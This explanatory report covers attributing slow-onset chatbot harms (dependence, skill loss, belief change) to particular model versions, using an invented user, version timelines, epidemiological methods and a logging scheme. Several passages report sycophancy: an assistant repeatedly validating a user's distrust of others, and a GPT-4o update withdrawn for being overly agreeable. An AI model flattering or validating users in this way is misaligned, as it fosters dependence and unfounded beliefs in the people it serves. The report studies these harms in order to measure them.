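# Attributing slow-onset harms across successive AI model versions

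## What slow-onset harms are and how long model versions last

Slow-onset harms from artificial intelligence, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up over months or years of ordinary use, without an accident that marks when they began. Attributing such a harm means working out whether AI use caused it and, if so, which system contributed. This is unusually hard with chatbots because companies replace the underlying model every few months and adjust it in between. Someone who notices a harm today may have used a dozen different systems under one product name. Most of the available methods come from drug safety monitoring, epidemiology (the study of disease in populations) and the law of latent injury, where harm can also surface years after its cause.

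Nadia, a housing officer, is an invented user with a realistic history; the model dates come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. In late November 2024 she starts paying for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and uses GPT-4o for difficult letters to tenants. By February she uses it for nearly all her letters. That spring she starts talking to it in the evenings about a quarrel with her sister. In August 2025 OpenAI makes GPT-5 the default. She dislikes it and switches back five days later, when GPT-4o returns to the menu for paying users. OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from the app in February 2026, and she then uses each default model in turn: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.

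In mid-November 2026, the internet goes out at work while she has a letter to write, and she cannot get past the second sentence. The same week, she realises that she has not asked a friend for advice in a year. She is also certain that her sister has always acted in bad faith, which she did not believe in 2024.

Nadia has suffered three harms at once. The first is dependence, as the assistant has replaced people she used to turn to. The second is skill loss, as she can no longer do unaided what she once did easily. The third is belief change, as she has slowly become convinced of something that no new evidence about her sister supports. But people also rely on good tools, let unneeded skills lapse and change their minds for good reasons, so these changes alone do not prove harm.

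### Why no single reply need look harmful

A reviewer who read all of Nadia's conversations might flag nothing. The letters were good, and the evening replies acknowledged her distress, offered a plausible reading of her sister's behaviour and broke no content rule. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe much the same pattern, in which a user keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted, and the assistant validates the same account in every session, in increasingly tailored terms. They present this as an illustration and do not claim that every system behaves this way.

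Li and colleagues' main point is that a claim about sustained use needs evidence about sustained use. Safety tests often sample a system's outputs and score them one by one. Passing such tests does not show that the system is safe to use every day for years, a blind spot they call "trajectory neglect". Their argument seems right however harmful chatbots turn out to be, because a score for one reply depends on that reply, while the harm depends on the whole sequence, including how often something recurs, the order of events, and what the person does between sessions. The hundredth reassurance can have a different effect from the first even if the wording is identical. Longer test conversations do not solve the problem if the reviewers label only the final answer.

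The same paper explains why slow harms are hard to attribute. A gradual loss of confidence leaves no text to inspect, unlike a dangerous answer. Users also have troubles of their own. If someone grows lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the loneliness, the loneliness may be driving the use, or both. An average over all users can also hide a group that is doing badly.

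There is little evidence yet that such harms occur, and the studies are short. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in which repeated contact with sycophantic AI (AI that agrees too readily) affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. They also cite a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues (2025), who found no significant effect from the types of chatbot use they assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but the amount of use was not randomised, so heavy use may have been a symptom of their problems rather than a cause. De Freitas and colleagues (2026) found that AI companions eased loneliness for a while. The argument about trajectories therefore establishes that output checks cannot clear a product for long-term use, but not that the product does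 harm.

Li and colleagues consider the objection that long studies are expensive and would delay useful products. They answer that the evidence required should depend on the AI's role, so a persistent personal adviser would need far more than a tool for one isolated task. This leaves open the problem that, by the time a two-year study of a chatbot produces results, the version its participants started with will probably be gone.

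### Snapshots, versions and aliases

"The model" can mean several things, and confusing them leads to wrong attributions. A snapshot is one fixed set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) with its own identifier, such as Anthropic's claude-opus-4-1-20250805. A version is the system as served between two changes that affect its behaviour. It includes the snapshot, the standing instructions the company gives it, the filters, the memory of past chats, and the routing that determines which snapshot answers a given message.

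A version can change while its snapshot stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Routing can also move users who reach their limit on the main model to a smaller fallback model that never appears in the menu. The heaviest users reach these limits most often, and they are also the most likely to develop a slow-onset harm.

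An alias is a stable name that can point to different snapshots. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the GPT-4o update of 27 March 2025 reached developers as the newest snapshot of "chatgpt-4o-latest". A developer who sent the same request to that alias the day before and the day after got answers from different weights. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* reports the same arrangement for GPT-5.5 Instant, under the name "chat-latest". The ChatGPT app has also had an alias, "Latest". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 when it arrived, while people who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on that model.

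Even a full model name may not identify a version. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* states that in August 2026 the company changed GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but not in its Work and Codex products. Two colleagues who both correctly report using GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have used different systems.

### How long a version lasts

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates for snapshots offered to developers, and most snapshot identifiers contain a date. The time between the two dates approximates a snapshot's lifetime, though it may be slightly too long because the identifier's date can fall somewhat before the public release. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months (5 August 2025 to 5 August 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 (29 September 2025 to 30 November 2026), Sonnet 3.7 lasted 12, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lasted 13 each. Some older snapshots lasted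 longer, including Opus 3 at 22 months and Haiku 3 at 25. These figures fit Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, which puts most deprecations around a year after release. Deprecation gives notice of retirement, which follows at least 60 days later.

ChatGPT's default model changes much faster. The table shows the default for paying users. Its dates come from OpenAI's two sets of release notes, except for the most recent changes. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported on 24 November that GPT-6.2 was already rolling out. A Spanish news report, Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), gives 23 December as GPT-5.6's retirement date.

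| Default in ChatGPT | Default from | Updates announced under the same name | Days as default | Leaves the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | before 12 Aug 2024 | 12 Aug, 3 Sep, 20 Nov 2024; 29 Jan, 27 Mar, 25 Apr (reversed 29 Apr), 12 May 2025 | at least 360 | 13 Feb 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 15 Aug, 3 Oct 2025 | 97 | 13 Feb 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | none listed | 29 | 11 Mar 2026 |
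| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 22 Jan, 10 Feb 2026 | 82 | 12 Jun 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 Mar 2026 | 16 Mar 2026 | 63 | about 5 Aug 2026 (as planned in May) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | 28 May, 24 Jun 2026 | 93 | no date listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 Aug 2026 | none listed | 62 | 23 Dec 2026 (scheduled) |
| GPT-6 | 7 Oct 2026 | none listed | about 48 | no date listed |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | about 24 Nov 2026 | none listed | current | no date listed |

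From GPT-5 to GPT-6, the median model stayed the default for 63 days. Including updates that kept the same name, there were 14 announced changes to the everyday model in 474 days, or one every 34 days. At that rate, the model changes about eleven times before a harm that takes a year to develop appears. By the same count, Nadia used at least fourteen versions under seven names. The true number may be higher, since companies can change a system without announcing it.

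The public record is less clear for users on the Free and low-cost Go plans. The release note of 7 October 2026 says they would get GPT-6 Luna from the next day, and *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported the same. But OpenAI's help page on choosing models says they receive GPT-5.6 Luna.

Successive versions can differ a good deal. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 after four days because its responses were overly agreeable. When GPT-5.6 took over in August 2026, OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts found that answers with a factual error were about 68 percent less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). The test did not measure whether the newer model fosters more or less dependence.

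### Default, in the app, open to developers

Anthropic's 12 to 14 months and OpenAI's 63 days measure different things, so they don't show that one company replaces models six times faster than the other. Anthropic's table covers how long developers can call a snapshot on platforms Anthropic operates; partner-run clouds set their own dates. OpenAI's 63 days is how long a model was the default in a consumer app. A third measure, how long users can still pick the model from a menu, falls between these two.

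GPT-5.1 was the default for 29 days but stayed in the app for 119. OpenAI's general rule is to keep a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after its successor appears, though GPT-5.6 is due to get only 77. GPT-4o is the clearest example of a model losing default status and availability at different times. It stopped being the default in August 2025 and left the app in February 2026, but developers' access did not change then. Researchers can treat its withdrawal from the app as a natural experiment. Release dates can also differ between products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced those models for Work, Codex and developers before GPT-6.2 reached ordinary chats.

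For attribution, the period when a version was the default indicates which version most people used. The period when it was available in the app matters for people who, like Nadia, seek out an older model because they are attached to it, and who may be the most prone to dependence. Outside researchers can test the snapshot only while it is available to developers. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for comparative studies among the downsides of retirement, although it has committed to preserving the weights. Even before retirement, a researcher who calls the snapshot directly tests only part of the version a person used, because the call doesn't include the app's instructions or that person's memory from the app.

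Users may experience no break when one model version replaces another. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.5. Anthropic advises people who miss an old model to turn on memory and let the new one search their past chats, so that it adapts to them sooner. A habit or belief that was forming with the old version can therefore keep developing with the new one, and the conversations that contributed to it can carry over too.

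### From first use to noticed harm

In epidemiology, exposure is a person's contact with the suspected cause of a harm, which here means using an AI system. An exposure history is the dated record of which versions the person used, how much they used each one, and for what. The induction period runs from the action of the cause to the start of the harm, and the latent period runs from then until the harm is detected. Time to onset is the time from first exposure to the first reported sign of harm.

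Take Nadia's writing. Suppose someone had tested it every month, without the assistant, and had seen the first clear drop in January 2026. Suppose also that what did the damage was her decision in February 2025 to hand over nearly all her letters. Then:

time to onset (24 months) = use before the cause acted (3) + induction period (11) + latent period (10)

She was using GPT-6 when she noticed the problem, but it became the default nine months after the decline began. It therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have worsened it. The same is true of every model she used after January 2026. The possible causes of the decline's onset are the versions of GPT-4o and five days of GPT-5.

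In practice nobody runs the monthly test. A complaint or clinic note usually records at most the 24-month total, which can be split in several ways. If the latent period is one month instead of ten, GPT-5.6 and even GPT-6 have to be considered again.

### Cause, version and responsibility

"Did ChatGPT do this to her?" combines three questions: whether AI use can cause this kind of harm, which version contributed, and who is responsible for it. Lawyers and epidemiologists call the first general causation, meaning whether an exposure can cause a harm in a population. Specific causation is whether it did so in Nadia's case, which needs evidence about her.

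General causation can be settled while the version stays unknown. Imagine a trial in which a thousand office workers, picked at random, get ChatGPT for a year and another thousand go without. At the end the users score 8 points lower on a writing test taken unaided. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, so a gap too large for chance means that access to the assistant caused the loss. But all the users went through the same versions in the same order. If there were five, and their effects simply add up, the trial yields

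c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ = 8

where each c is the loss due to one version. That is one equation with five unknowns. The first version may account for all 8 points, or each may account for 1.6. Recruiting a million people would make the 8 more precise and would not help to divide it. To do that, researchers need people whose version histories differ.

Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer without working out which brand had harmed which smoker. The parallel with chatbots is limited because cigarettes probably resemble one another more than chatbot versions do, and because a trial result describes the mix of versions people used that year. Still, a company that replies "nobody can tell which version it was" hasn't addressed whether its product causes the harm.

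OpenAI served all fourteen versions that Nadia used, so the company can be identified even if no one knows which version mattered. If she had switched to Anthropic's Claude halfway through, not knowing which version mattered could leave her unable to hold either company to account.

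## Defining the harm and estimating when it appears

If Nadia went to a doctor or a lawyer, she would probably say that she can no longer write, has lost touch with her friends and has turned against her sister. Two careful listeners could disagree about whether any of this is harm. Epidemiologists avoid such disagreements by writing a case definition, a rule for who counts as having the harm. For slow harms, the rule must also give a date when the harm appeared, since that date determines which model versions could have contributed.

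A case definition specifies an instrument (a test or questionnaire), a baseline to compare the result with, a threshold, how long the change must last, and what doesn't count. The table gives a working definition for each of Nadia's three harms. The numbers are starting points, not clinical cut-offs, and a study would finalize them before collecting data.

| | Emotional dependence | Skill loss | Belief change |
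|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Five-point dependence scale; weekly hours with other people | Timed task without AI, marked by someone who doesn't know its date | Certainty in one named belief, from 0 to 100; willingness to consider contrary evidence |
| Baseline | Hours with people before first use | Same kind of task before regular use | Both measures before the belief comes up in chats |
| Threshold | Score of 3 or more, and hours with people down by a quarter | Score below the person's normal range | Certainty up by 30 points, and less willingness |
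| Must last | Three months | One month, tested on several days | One month, asked away from the chatbot |
| Benefit or ordinary change | Heavy use alongside a steady social life; contact that fell before use rose | Better work with AI; a skill the person no longer needs | A change that follows new evidence; a view the person still revises when challenged |

By these rules, Nadia's one failed letter during an internet outage does not count as skill loss. But her office probably still has letters she wrote before November 2024, and a colleague could mark them alongside new ones she writes unaided. Her call history could show how often she used to speak to friends, and old messages might show what she thought of her sister in 2024. Most people who notice a slow harm will have to reconstruct a baseline from records like these.

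A study that counts people whose scores worsen by a set amount should also count those whose scores improve by that amount. Test scores vary from day to day, so some people will cross any threshold by chance. If 60 people in 1,000 get worse by the set amount and 55 get better by it, the 60 declines are weak evidence of harm.

Dating the onset of a harm also requires a rule. Karimi, Star and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset* that "onset" in drug safety reports may mean the first symptom, the diagnosis or the point when the reaction became serious. For AI harms, the case record should give separate dates for the first measured change, when the person noticed and when they told someone. In Nadia's example, the first two dates were ten months apart.

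### Emotional dependence

The five-point scale in the table measures distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. It comes from a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). After one week of use, the average score was 1.45 with a standard deviation of 0.73, so a score of 3 is about two standard deviations above average. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people and compulsive use separately, which matters because one of these outcomes can change without the others. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), people who chatted daily about personal matters grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

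In the MIT trial, 981 participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes.

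Li and colleagues cite no significant effect from the assigned types of use. The March 2025 paper does report small effects, such as slightly less dependence with voice than with text, but only after adjusting for time spent. Because voice led people to chat for longer, that adjustment partly undoes the randomisation.

The trial is also a poor guide to when dependence begins. The first dependence score came after a week of use, so any change during that week is part of the baseline. In addition, 47 percent of participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so their exposure began before the trial.

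A smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had a proper comparison group. It assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of 65 Replika users said they had kept using the app, while 40 of 65 word-game players said they had kept playing.

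This is fairly good evidence that people paid to try a companion chatbot do not quickly become dependent on it. It is much weaker evidence about people who seek one out, and it is no evidence about what happens in month six.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study of AI companionship so far. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, between September 2024 and September 2025, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to stay engaged, and those with higher engagement at follow-up had lower well-being, even after adjusting for their earlier well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link. The effects were small, and the indirect effect of early engagement on well-being,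 through later engagement, was 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations.

A year is long enough for a slow harm to appear, but this study had only two surveys, so a change could have happened at any point between them. The same survey measured later engagement, time with people and well-being, so unhappiness could have led people to withdraw and chat more, rather than the other way round. About 84 percent of participants had already used the platform for more than three months when the study began, so the baseline includes any harm from those months.

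Dropout is another problem, since 63 percent of participants did not return. Most of the loss came from people leaving the recruitment site, but heavier users were also less likely to come back. If the people who fared worst were among those who did not return, the study understates the harm. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction for dropout, but it cannot account for differences they did not measure. They also had no access to Character.AI's model updates, so their result describes a year of use across an unknown series of versions.

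Interviews help explain why users misjudge when their dependence began. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people over six months who already used general chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with work or school tasks and drifted into personal matters without noticing. One recalled, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". If this is common, users will usually date the start of the problem too late.

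The same interviews show why the definition needs its last row. Several participants had lost access to therapy because of cost or insurance, and many valued having somewhere to talk without judgment. Counting all emotional reliance as harm would include people for whom the chatbot replaced nothing. The sample is too small and too selective to show how common either pattern is.

### Skill loss

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" to mean the decline of a skill that a person once had, and attributes it to disuse that builds up through many reasonable decisions to delegate. AI may also have harmed someone who never learned a skill, such as writing a formal letter. That is a failure to learn, so measuring it requires comparing the person with similar learners rather than with their own past.

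People must take skill tests without the AI assistant, because scores achieved with its help can misrepresent what they can do alone. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used people's scores from a middle phase, when AI help was available, to predict their scores in a final phase without it. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not. Self-reports of decline are little more reliable. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not know how much their skills have declined, and often play it down when they do.

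Testers should also wait until the day after the last AI session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people, who did worse at maths and reading problems on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant. They are very unlikely to have lost the skill that quickly. They also gave up more readily, which seems a likelier explanation. A tester who took Nadia's assistant away mid-afternoon might measure the same effect and mistake it for deskilling.

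Evidence about real skills over months comes mostly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks. This AI is very different from a chatbot, but clinics keep good records of what each doctor finds. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

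If AI caused that drop, skill loss can appear within three months. But no clinic in the study went without AI, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could also explain it. Three months is too short to show whether the drop grows, levels off or reverses.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They all used the same software version, which is unusual for this subject. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

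| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other procedures when they did their unaided ones, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the software, since it did not help them find more polyps.

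The trial also does not rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds of detection 24 percent lower than before. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and they were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss.

A case definition therefore needs to include how long before the test the person last used AI. A rule that requires the loss to last through a month without AI would miss a temporary decline like the one Budzyń and colleagues may have found, even though such a decline would have harmed patients. It makes sense to count loss during use and loss after stopping as separate outcomes.

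*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt et al., 2026) describes a slower decline. The year-long study involved 42 professionals at a hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment for cancer. In the early months, planning was 15 percent faster, but some staff checked fewer alternatives and felt their instincts dulling. These worries became more concrete around month six, and by month nine at least three dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans, said they had become slower at planning by hand.

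These dates are approximate. Nobody timed the dosimetrists' manual planning before the tool arrived, and there was no comparison hospital. The interviews took place in months 2 to 3, 5 to 7 and 10 to 11, so part of the apparent sequence may reflect when the researchers asked. During the year, the researchers also added a feature that showed users their colleagues' reasoning, to reduce over-reliance. The study gives a plausible order of events, from less checking to slower work, but not the rate at which people reach each stage.

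The largest study that measures when harm appears is about learning. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students for up to 30 months. It compared changes in students' scores after they began using AI with changes among students who never did. Scores in monthly closed-book exams barely moved in the first month but were down by about 20 percent within six months. The full losses on the high-school and college entrance exams, 24 and 18 percent respectively, appeared only after about two years.

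The harm from the same habit therefore seemed to appear after six months or two years, depending on the exam. The monthly exams cover recent lessons, while the entrance exams test what students have learned over years. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies underestimate the long-run harm.

Their estimates depend on the assumption that, without AI, users' scores would have moved in parallel with non-users'. Students chose whether to use AI, and starting to lose interest in school might have led some both to take it up and to do worse. The two-year figure is also based on the few students who had started using AI by about June 2023, who may have been unusual.

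Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, so the harm seems to depend on how students use the tool. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent by June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers adapted, but the chatbots also changed a great deal over those two years, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

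The randomised studies last minutes or weeks, and none of the longer studies is randomised. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also notes this pattern in its overview of the research. None of these studies measures an experienced adult's ability to write a difficult letter over two years, the period in which Nadia lost hers.

### Belief change

Belief change is the hardest of the three to define, because changing one's mind is often good. It helps to measure how a person holds a belief as well as what they believe. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) proposes asking people after a conversation how certain and how agitated they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence, and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour. A transcript cannot replace these questions, since two people can write much the same words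 in very different states of mind.

For Nadia, the belief would be that her sister has always acted in bad faith. If she became more certain after finding a dishonest letter, that would be ordinary learning. If her certainty rose from 30 to 90 with no new facts, and she now dismissed a kind message from her sister as a trick, she would meet the definition once this had lasted a month. An interviewer should also ask about an unrelated belief, because some people become more certain of everything during a bad year.

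There is less evidence on timing for this harm than for the others. Morrin describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks, and a few publicly reported cases that built up over months. These accounts come from clinicians and the press, who are more likely to hear about a quick collapse than about someone slowly growing hostile to a relative, so "days or weeks" may describe the most visible cases rather than the usual ones. Nobody has counted all the users at risk either, which is why Morrin wants clinicians to collect reports systematically and link them to health records. Until someone does that, or repeats the certainty questions with the same people over many months, any figure for the usual onset of this harm is a guess.

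### Why short follow-up makes onset look early

A time-to-onset curve shows what share of eventual cases have appeared by each point after first use. None of the studies above provides one. Strömberg and colleagues come closest, but they track the average loss in scores over time, not the share of students who have crossed a threshold. A hypothetical curve can still show what share of cases a short study would detect.

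The Weibull distribution is a common choice for such curves. If *m* is the median time to onset and *k* is the shape, the share of eventual cases that have appeared by time *t* is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−(t/m)^k)

With a shape of 1, an eventual case who has not yet shown the harm is equally likely to do so in any month. With a shape of 2, the monthly risk starts near zero and rises steadily, which seems reasonable for a harm that builds up through use. If the shape is 2 and the median is 12 months, F(4) is about 7 percent and F(13) is about 56 percent.

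Suppose a company replaces a version after four months, roughly as long as GPT-5.1 stayed in the ChatGPT app. A thousand people start using AI on the day the version launches, and 200 of them will eventually develop the harm. Only about 15 of the 200 will show it before the replacement. If the thousand people instead start at an even rate over the four months, they will have used the version for an average of only two months when it is replaced, and about 5 of the 200 cases (2.5 percent) will have appeared. The other 195 will appear after the replacement, when those people are using a different model.

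The cases that do appear are also misleading, because they are the quickest ones:

| Follow-up | Share of eventual cases seen | Median onset among cases seen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, users join evenly | 2.5% | 2.0 months |
| 4 months, all join on day one | 7% | 2.8 months |
| 13 months, all join on day one | 56% | 8.2 months |
| Until every case has appeared | 100% | 12 months |

An analyst who had only the first row's cases would conclude that the harm typically starts after two months, when the true figure is a year. Statisticians call this right truncation, meaning that cases appearing after the cut-off are missing from the data. The remedy is to also record people who have not developed the harm and how long each has used AI. The analyst can then see that nearly everyone is still early in their exposure, so the low count is weak evidence about what happens at month twelve.

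Drug safety data show a similar distortion. Karimi and colleagues used VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions, to compare six drugs usually taken for three weeks or less with six usually taken for three months or more. For hepatitis, which tends to develop slowly, the typical reported onset was 7.5 days with the short treatments and 28 days with the long ones. A separate prospective study found a median onset of 42 days for drug-induced liver injury. The gap probably arises because people are less inclined to suspect or report a drug once they have stopped taking it.

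The effect was large enough to reverse the order of two reactions. Angioedema, a swelling that usually comes on quickly, had a typical reported onset of 8 days with the long treatments, slightly later than hepatitis with the short ones. Treatment length may not explain all of this, since the two groups contained different drugs. Most of the short treatments were also antibiotics, so the infections being treated could have caused some of the early hepatitis.

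Once a chatbot version is replaced, users have less reason to think about it, as patients do with a drug after a short treatment ends, but users go on using the chatbot in its new version. They may therefore fail to report a late harm from the old version, as happens with drugs, or they may blame the new one. Either way, the old version seems to have caused only harms that appear quickly.

Longer follow-up helps, but it is hard to know how long is enough. Amiodarone, a heart drug, can cause an underactive thyroid as late as 39 months after the first dose, according to Hendrix, Yasar and colleagues (2024), in *Prescription Sequence Symmetry Analysis (PSSA) to assess prescribing cascades*. They also warn that over longer periods, the drug's effects become harder to separate from those of ageing, illness and other changes in people's lives. To measure time from the start of treatment, researchers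 using PSSA include only people with no recent prescription for the drug. For chatbots, that would mean following people from their first use of any assistant, and people who have not yet used one are getting harder to find.

In this invented example, the share of cases visible at four months depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape and median. With the same 12-month median, the share is 21 percent if the shape is 1 and 2.5 percent if it is 3. If the shape is 2 but the median is six months, the share is 27 percent. A company that wants to call a version safe after four months therefore has to state and justify the onset curve it assumes.

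The same arithmetic, with a 12-month median and a shape of 2, implies that about 0.2 percent of eventual cases would appear within the Replika trial's 21 days. Even if a fifth of the 78 people who completed the Replika arm were going to develop the harm through continued use, the expected number of cases by the end of the trial would be 0.04, so the trial would almost certainly have found none.

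## Recording which version each person used

If Nadia tried to list the versions she had used from memory, receipts and OpenAI's release notes, she would get some of them wrong. In late 2025 she had GPT-4o selected, but on her worst evenings GPT-5 may have written the replies. From October, OpenAI sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, even if the user had selected another non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would have told her which model was active if she had asked, but she had no reason to ask. For an accurate exposure history, the system needs to record which version wrote each reply at the time.

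### What a log entry needs

A company can change what a user experiences by altering any of at least six layers of the system. For each layer, the table lists one dated change to ChatGPT and the log field that would record it. The changes come from OpenAI's notes on the app and on its models.

| Layer | Example of a change | What to log for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 Oct 2025: GPT-5 Instant gets better at recognising distress | Snapshot identifier |
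| System instructions | 12 May 2025: GPT-4o gets new instructions about generating images | Code for the exact text |
| Filters | 3 Sep 2026: new safety monitoring can pause a GPT-6 Astra conversation | Filter version, and whether it acted |
| Routing | 14 Sep 2026: Plus and Pro lose automatic switching to longer reasoning, except for safety | Model selected, model that answered, reason for any switch |
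| Memory | 25 Apr 2025: GPT-4o changes when it saves memories (reversed 29 Apr) | Saved items and past chats that the reply drew on |
| Reasoning time | 10 Jan 2026: GPT-5.2 Thinking gets less time to think | Setting chosen, and reasoning actually used |

Each entry also needs the time, a code for the person, the product (chat, voice or a work tool), the length of the exchange and its broad purpose. For the system instructions, the company can log a hash (a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does) and keep the full text in one central file.

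The last row shows why a log should record what the system did as well as what the user chose. When OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings in January 2026, it also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake and took 25 days to restore it. In a log that recorded only the word "Extended", those 25 days would look the same as any others.

Routing matters most for heavy users. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for users on the Free and Go plans on 29 October 2026. On the Plus and Pro plans, the change applied only to the model that can take over after a user reaches the message limit. A heavy user on Plus could therefore be switched to a less flattering model partway through the day, with both models called GPT-6. Flattery is a suspected cause of dependence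 and belief change, so a study of either harm would need to distinguish between the two models.

Spoken conversations need their own label. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the voice feature ran on a different model from the text version of GPT-4o, so voice did not change when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app. Since September 2026, the voice model has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, so two models can contribute to one spoken conversation.

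### Conversations that outlast their model

Users could still continue old GPT-4o conversations after the model was retired, as later happened with GPT-5.2. According to the same help page, these conversations now continue on GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.3 Instant came out 18 days after GPT-4o left the app, so another model, presumably GPT-5.2, must have handled them in between, which the page does not mention. Organisations on business and education plans kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (chatbots that users set up with their own instructions) for another seven weeks.

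Each reply therefore needs its own version label. Suppose Nadia kept one long conversation about her sister from spring 2025 to November 2026. Labelling the whole conversation by its start date would attribute it all to GPT-4o, and labelling it by the latest model would attribute it all to GPT-6. Either label would be wrong for a large part of the conversation.

Newer models can also draw on what users shared earlier about their interests, preferences and goals, according to OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*. If ChatGPT saved a note in 2025 that Nadia's sister manipulates her, that note could influence what GPT-5.2 wrote a year later. The log should therefore show when ChatGPT created each memory and under which version. Users can document part of this themselves, because ChatGPT now shows which past chats and files it used for a reply (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate,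 and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade*, May 2026).

A user's visible chat history still has gaps. It omits temporary chats unless the user saves them. Some people also have two accounts with separate chats and memory, so one account may hold only part of a person's exposure history.

### What companies disclose

Outside researchers can reconstruct a version history only from what companies publish. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the disclosures of nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They define a silent update as a change in a system's behaviour that the provider does not publicly link to a named version and date.

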